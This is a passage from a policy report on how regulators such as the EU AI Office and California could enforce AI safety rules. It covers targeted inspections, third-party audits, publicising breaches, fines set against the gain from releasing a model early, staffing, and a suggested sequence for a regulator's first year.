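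The extra inspections found fewer extreme violators than the regulator's usual inspections. When officials chose which plants to inspect, they visited half of them less than once a year but might make ten visits a year to those they expected to be dirtiest. Duflo and her co-authors estimated that an inspection reduced pollution three times as much when officials chose the plant as when it was chosen at random.

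Officials can use discretion to spare companies with political influence. Discretion also works only as well as the officials' information, which was poor even in Gujarat. The AI Office can question every leading developer, so deciding which of their claims to check is harder than deciding whom to question. It could reasonably start with the tests that a developer relied on most when deciding to release a model.

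### Audits and compliance reviews of AI developers

Several research groups want outside experts to check AI developers. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) proposes that an independent reviewer assess whether a developer follows its own safety framework. This proposal fits well with California's SB 53, which makes those frameworks binding.

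A reviewer would first turn the framework into a list of specific checks. If the framework promises outside testing of any model with advanced hacking skills, the reviewer could ask who decides which models have such skills, whether the test report predates the release, and who approved the release after reading it. The reviewer would then look for answers in internal documents and staff interviews. For a more ambitious review, Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing a large accounting firm with a firm that evaluates models, and holding back certain releases until the developer complies in key areas.

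Such a review can confirm that a company kept its promises but not that the promises were adequate, so a company with a vague framework could pass easily. Homewood and colleagues treat adequacy as a separate question that would need a different kind of review.

Reviews also create risks. Homewood and colleagues cite an insider at Amazon Web Services who noticed a weakness during a security review and later used it to access data held by the bank Capital One. A reviewer who copied a model's weights could do far more damage. Developers can reduce this risk by recording which files reviewers open and letting them read the most sensitive ones only on site. Staff may also say less to an outsider if they expect to get in trouble for talking.

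In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want audits to also cover security, models used only inside the company and how managers make safety decisions. They distinguish four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Only at the highest level could auditors rule out serious deception by the company.

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier developers and say the most advanced ones should reach the second soon. They say the top two levels are not yet feasible. Even a good audit today therefore cannot rule out that the developer hid something important, so a regulator should not treat it as proof of compliance. The results also go out of date quickly, because a developer may change a model within days.

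Many of the co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so some of them could gain from more auditing. But they openly acknowledge the conflict of interest when a company pays its own auditor. They recommend that auditors disclose financial ties and wait before moving between jobs at auditors and developers, and call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. The Gujarat results suggest that how auditors are paid and repeat checks deserve priority, because limits on who may audit whom had achieved little there.

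A legislature could copy the Gujarat design by making developers pay into a common fund. The regulator would then choose the auditors and send a second team to repeat some of their tests. But it would be hard to find enough auditors without ties to developers. Repeating a test is also harder than taking another pollution reading, because two competent teams can get different results from the same model by prompting it differently.

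None of the current AI laws goes that far. Illinois will require annual independent audits, but letting developers choose and pay their own auditors would create the same conflict of interest as in Gujarat. California requires developers only to describe how they use outside assessors. Under the EU's Code of Practice, providers normally arrange their own outside evaluations. The EU's AI Office can appoint experts and test a model itself, which is the closest equivalent to Gujarat's repeat readings, but it had not announced any such test by early December 2026.

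### Publicising breaches

Publicity can influence companies that the regulator never inspects. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration began issuing press releases whenever the fines from an inspection exceeded about $40,000. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) compared the effects of inspections with fines just above and just below this cutoff. Since a workplace fined $41,000 is much like one fined $39,000, any large difference afterwards was probably due to the publicity.

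After a press release, other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres committed 73% fewer violations and had fewer injuries. Johnson estimated that the agency would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did. This estimate depends a good deal on the method, and his 2017 draft gave a more cautious minimum of 40 inspections.

Shimshack and Ward found that paper mills reacted to fines at other mills, but not to milder sanctions. Johnson's results are consistent with this, because every workplace in his comparison had also paid a fine. His results suggest that a fine deters more when other companies hear about it, but they do not show that a regulator could rely on publicity alone.

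The improvement occurred only where trade unions were strong. According to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), this was probably because bad publicity helped workers demand safer conditions, and unions gave them the power to do so. Few AI engineers belong to a union, but the best ones are hard to replace, so they may have similar influence if they care about the breach. Business customers could also pressure a developer by asking about its safety record before signing a contract.

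Publicity may add less in the AI industry, where every developer already knew about the attack on Hugging Face. A regulator can still tell them which precaution was missing and which duty the company breached. But naming a company before establishing the facts could punish an innocent one, and describing a security weakness before the company fixes it could help attackers.

The EU has made limited use of publicity. The Commission at first kept the recipients of its information requests secret, and it has published no findings about any of them. California's transparency duties allowed the Midas Project to accuse OpenAI publicly. But the state's own summaries of incident reports will be anonymous, so other developers may learn what went wrong, but none will have to fear being named.

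### Fines and the gain from an early release

The EU's maximum fine is about eleven days of a company's sales. Whether that is enough to deter a company depends on what it gains from breaking the rules. A developer may gain most by releasing a model some weeks early instead of finishing the safety tests.

A developer with a current turnover of €20 billion a year takes in about €385 million a week. If a new model raises its sales by a quarter and half of the extra revenue is profit, each week of early release is worth about €48 million. The table shows how early the developer would have to release the model for the extra profit to exceed the fine, if it were certain to pay the fine.

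| Turnover in the preceding financial year | Fine | Early release worth the same as the fine |
|---|---|---|
| €20 billion | Maximum, €600 million | 12.5 weeks |
| €20 billion | 4% of the maximum, €24 million | 3.5 days |
| €5 billion | Maximum, €150 million | 3 weeks |
| €5 billion | 4% of the maximum, €6 million | Less than a day |

The maximum fine would deter this developer from skipping a month of tests if its turnover were stable, but not if turnover had quadrupled since the preceding financial year, because the ceiling depends on the earlier, lower figure. A fine of 4% of the maximum would deter almost nothing, although that share was high compared with most first fines under earlier digital laws. If the developer thought it had only a 50% chance of having to pay, all the periods in the table would halve.

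This crude calculation leaves out the lasting advantage of reaching customers before a competitor does, which would make an early release more attractive, and the damage to the developer's reputation if something went wrong. But it shows why the size of the first fines matters more than the ceiling, and why a fast-growing company has less reason to be deterred by a fine. A slower case would raise the ceiling if the Commission counts turnover in the year before its decision, though the company would also have had its gain for longer.

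One remedy is to base the fine on the developer's gain. The US Environmental Protection Agency calculates its fines mainly from the gravity of the violation and the economic benefit to the plant. A regulator that did the same here would start at €48 million for each week of early release and add an amount for gravity. The AI Act does not require the Commission to do this, but the Commission could probably justify it because a fine must be dissuasive. It would need the developer's sales figures and a defensible estimate of how much the early release contributed to them, which the developer would certainly dispute.

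Restricting access to the market avoids some of these problems because the cost to a company rises with its current sales. If the same developer earned a fifth of its turnover in the EU and had to withdraw all its products there, it would lose about €38 million in profit each week, and its total loss would exceed the maximum fine after sixteen weeks. Keeping only the new model off the EU market would cost the developer less, but it would still remove the EU part of the gain from releasing early, while leaving what the developer earned elsewhere.

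Withdrawing a model also hurts its customers. A hospital or software company that depends on the model would have to switch at short notice, and the Commission would hesitate to cause this over a missing document. The threat of withdrawal is therefore credible mainly for new models, which few people rely on yet, and for serious risks.

SB 53 gives California no such power. Its maximum penalty is $1 million, which the developer in the example would gain in about three and a half hours.

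### The AI Office's staff and budget

Reports about the AI Office's size differ mostly because they count different things. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, refers to the unit that evaluates models. A Commission official put the AI safety team at 38 in the same week, and the New York Times counted about 40 in September, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Virkkunen put the number at more than 40 and said most had technical backgrounds. These figures probably all describe the same unit at slightly different times.

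The 38 extra posts were probably still only proposed, as the Commission official told Soares, although Financial Express, citing the Associated Press, reported in July that the EU had already added the staff.

Even with those posts, the Office would be small for its task. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy organisation Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Office's safety and compliance teams had 72 people in July. If all of them and all 38 new colleagues worked only on these models, there would be 110. Since the Omnibus, the Office has also had to supervise many AI systems.

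The AI Office has also had trouble finding senior experts. When it had about 125 staff, it still had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reported that by the time enforcement began, the Office had appointed an adviser, Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate. The Scientific Panel's 60 experts can help, but they do not work for the Office full time.

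Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, said in 2025 that it had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year in funding. The AI Office's evaluation budget is harder to establish. One indication is that in 2025 the Commission invited bids worth about €9 million for outside technical help with AI safety, including evaluations. The British figure is about eight times as large, but it also covers research that a regulator might not do.

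The British institute cannot punish anyone and can test models only if developers agree. The EU's AI Office can demand access but has fewer staff to make use of it, at least one of whom came from the British institute, according to Transformer. Closer cooperation with the institute would help the EU more than a larger maximum fine, though developers might show the institute less if they thought its findings would lead to EU fines.

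Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, said after the summer's incidents that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. Hiring more staff would address only part of this criticism, because commissioners also have to be willing to act on what the staff find.

### American pressure on the Commission

In December 2025, weeks after the Commission fined X, the US government barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who helped create the EU's digital rules, from entering the country. After the Commission fined Google €890 million in July 2026, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price".

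Such threats matter because the AI Office is part of the Commission, which also conducts the EU's trade negotiations. The same commissioners have to weigh a fine on an American developer against possible tariffs on European cars. National data protection authorities are less exposed to this conflict, since the GDPR requires them to be independent of their governments.

The Google fine shows that American pressure does not stop the Commission from acting. That pressure may still affect how long a case takes or whether one begins, and outsiders would seldom find out. If developers even suspect this, the threat of a fine deters them less. According to the New York Times article that Uuk summarises, the commissioners had not decided by late September whether to tighten AI regulation, partly because of possible geopolitical repercussions.

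The pressure may ease somewhat. Uuk reports that the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and that Commission President von der Leyen now sees Congress as a possible partner for talks on global AI rules, though she expects the talks to take time. But President Trump still directs American trade policy.

Escalation is particularly useful in this position. Blundell and his co-authors point out that rising penalties suit regulators who find it difficult to impose fines, because the threat of a high fine persuades many companies to make repairs before the regulator has to impose one. The Commission could also publish its priorities and its method for calculating fines before it opens a case, which would make it harder to accuse it of choosing a target or an amount for political reasons. It can also now point out that California, where OpenAI is based, is suing the company over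 the same attack the Commission is asking about.

### A regulator's first year

The evidence supports roughly the following order for a regulator with a small staff and powers like the AI Office's:

1. Before enforcement begins, publish guidance, priorities and a method for calculating fines.
2. In the first three months, put the same questions to every developer of the most advanced models. Set a final deadline for breaches that anyone can see, such as a missing training-data summary.
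3. By the sixth month, check some of the answers by repeating the developers' own tests, with evaluators whom the regulator chooses and pays.
4. By the ninth month, open proceedings against companies that missed the deadline or gave misleading answers. Name them and explain what they did wrong.
5. By the end of the year, finish one simple case and announce how much more a second breach will cost.

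At any point, the regulator should go straight to restricting a model if the danger is serious and urgent.

Most of the first cases under earlier digital laws took more than a year, so a fine within the first year would be fast. A case about an unanswered request or a misleading reply is the most realistic candidate for a fine that early, because the regulator does not have to judge how safe a model is. In December 2016 the European Commission formally accused Facebook of giving misleading information during the review of its purchase of WhatsApp. It fined the company €110 million less than five months later.

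The AI Office has followed this order fairly closely so far, but it has not announced any tests of its own, and its rules still contain no formula for fines.

The strongest objection is that under this sequence the regulator spends the first year on the breaches that matter least. A missing summary is easy to prove but has little to do with whether a model might escape its developer's control. Other companies could conclude that the regulator cares mainly about paperwork and focus on improving theirs. A developer might also release several models in a year, so its users could have moved on to a newer model by the time the regulator escalated to a serious sanction over an earlier one.

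Going straight to restriction addresses this only if the regulator can recognise a dangerous model in time. That depends on the third step, testing, which needs the most expertise and is the easiest to postpone when staff are short. A regulator that cannot do everything in its first year should therefore drop some paperwork cases before it drops the tests.
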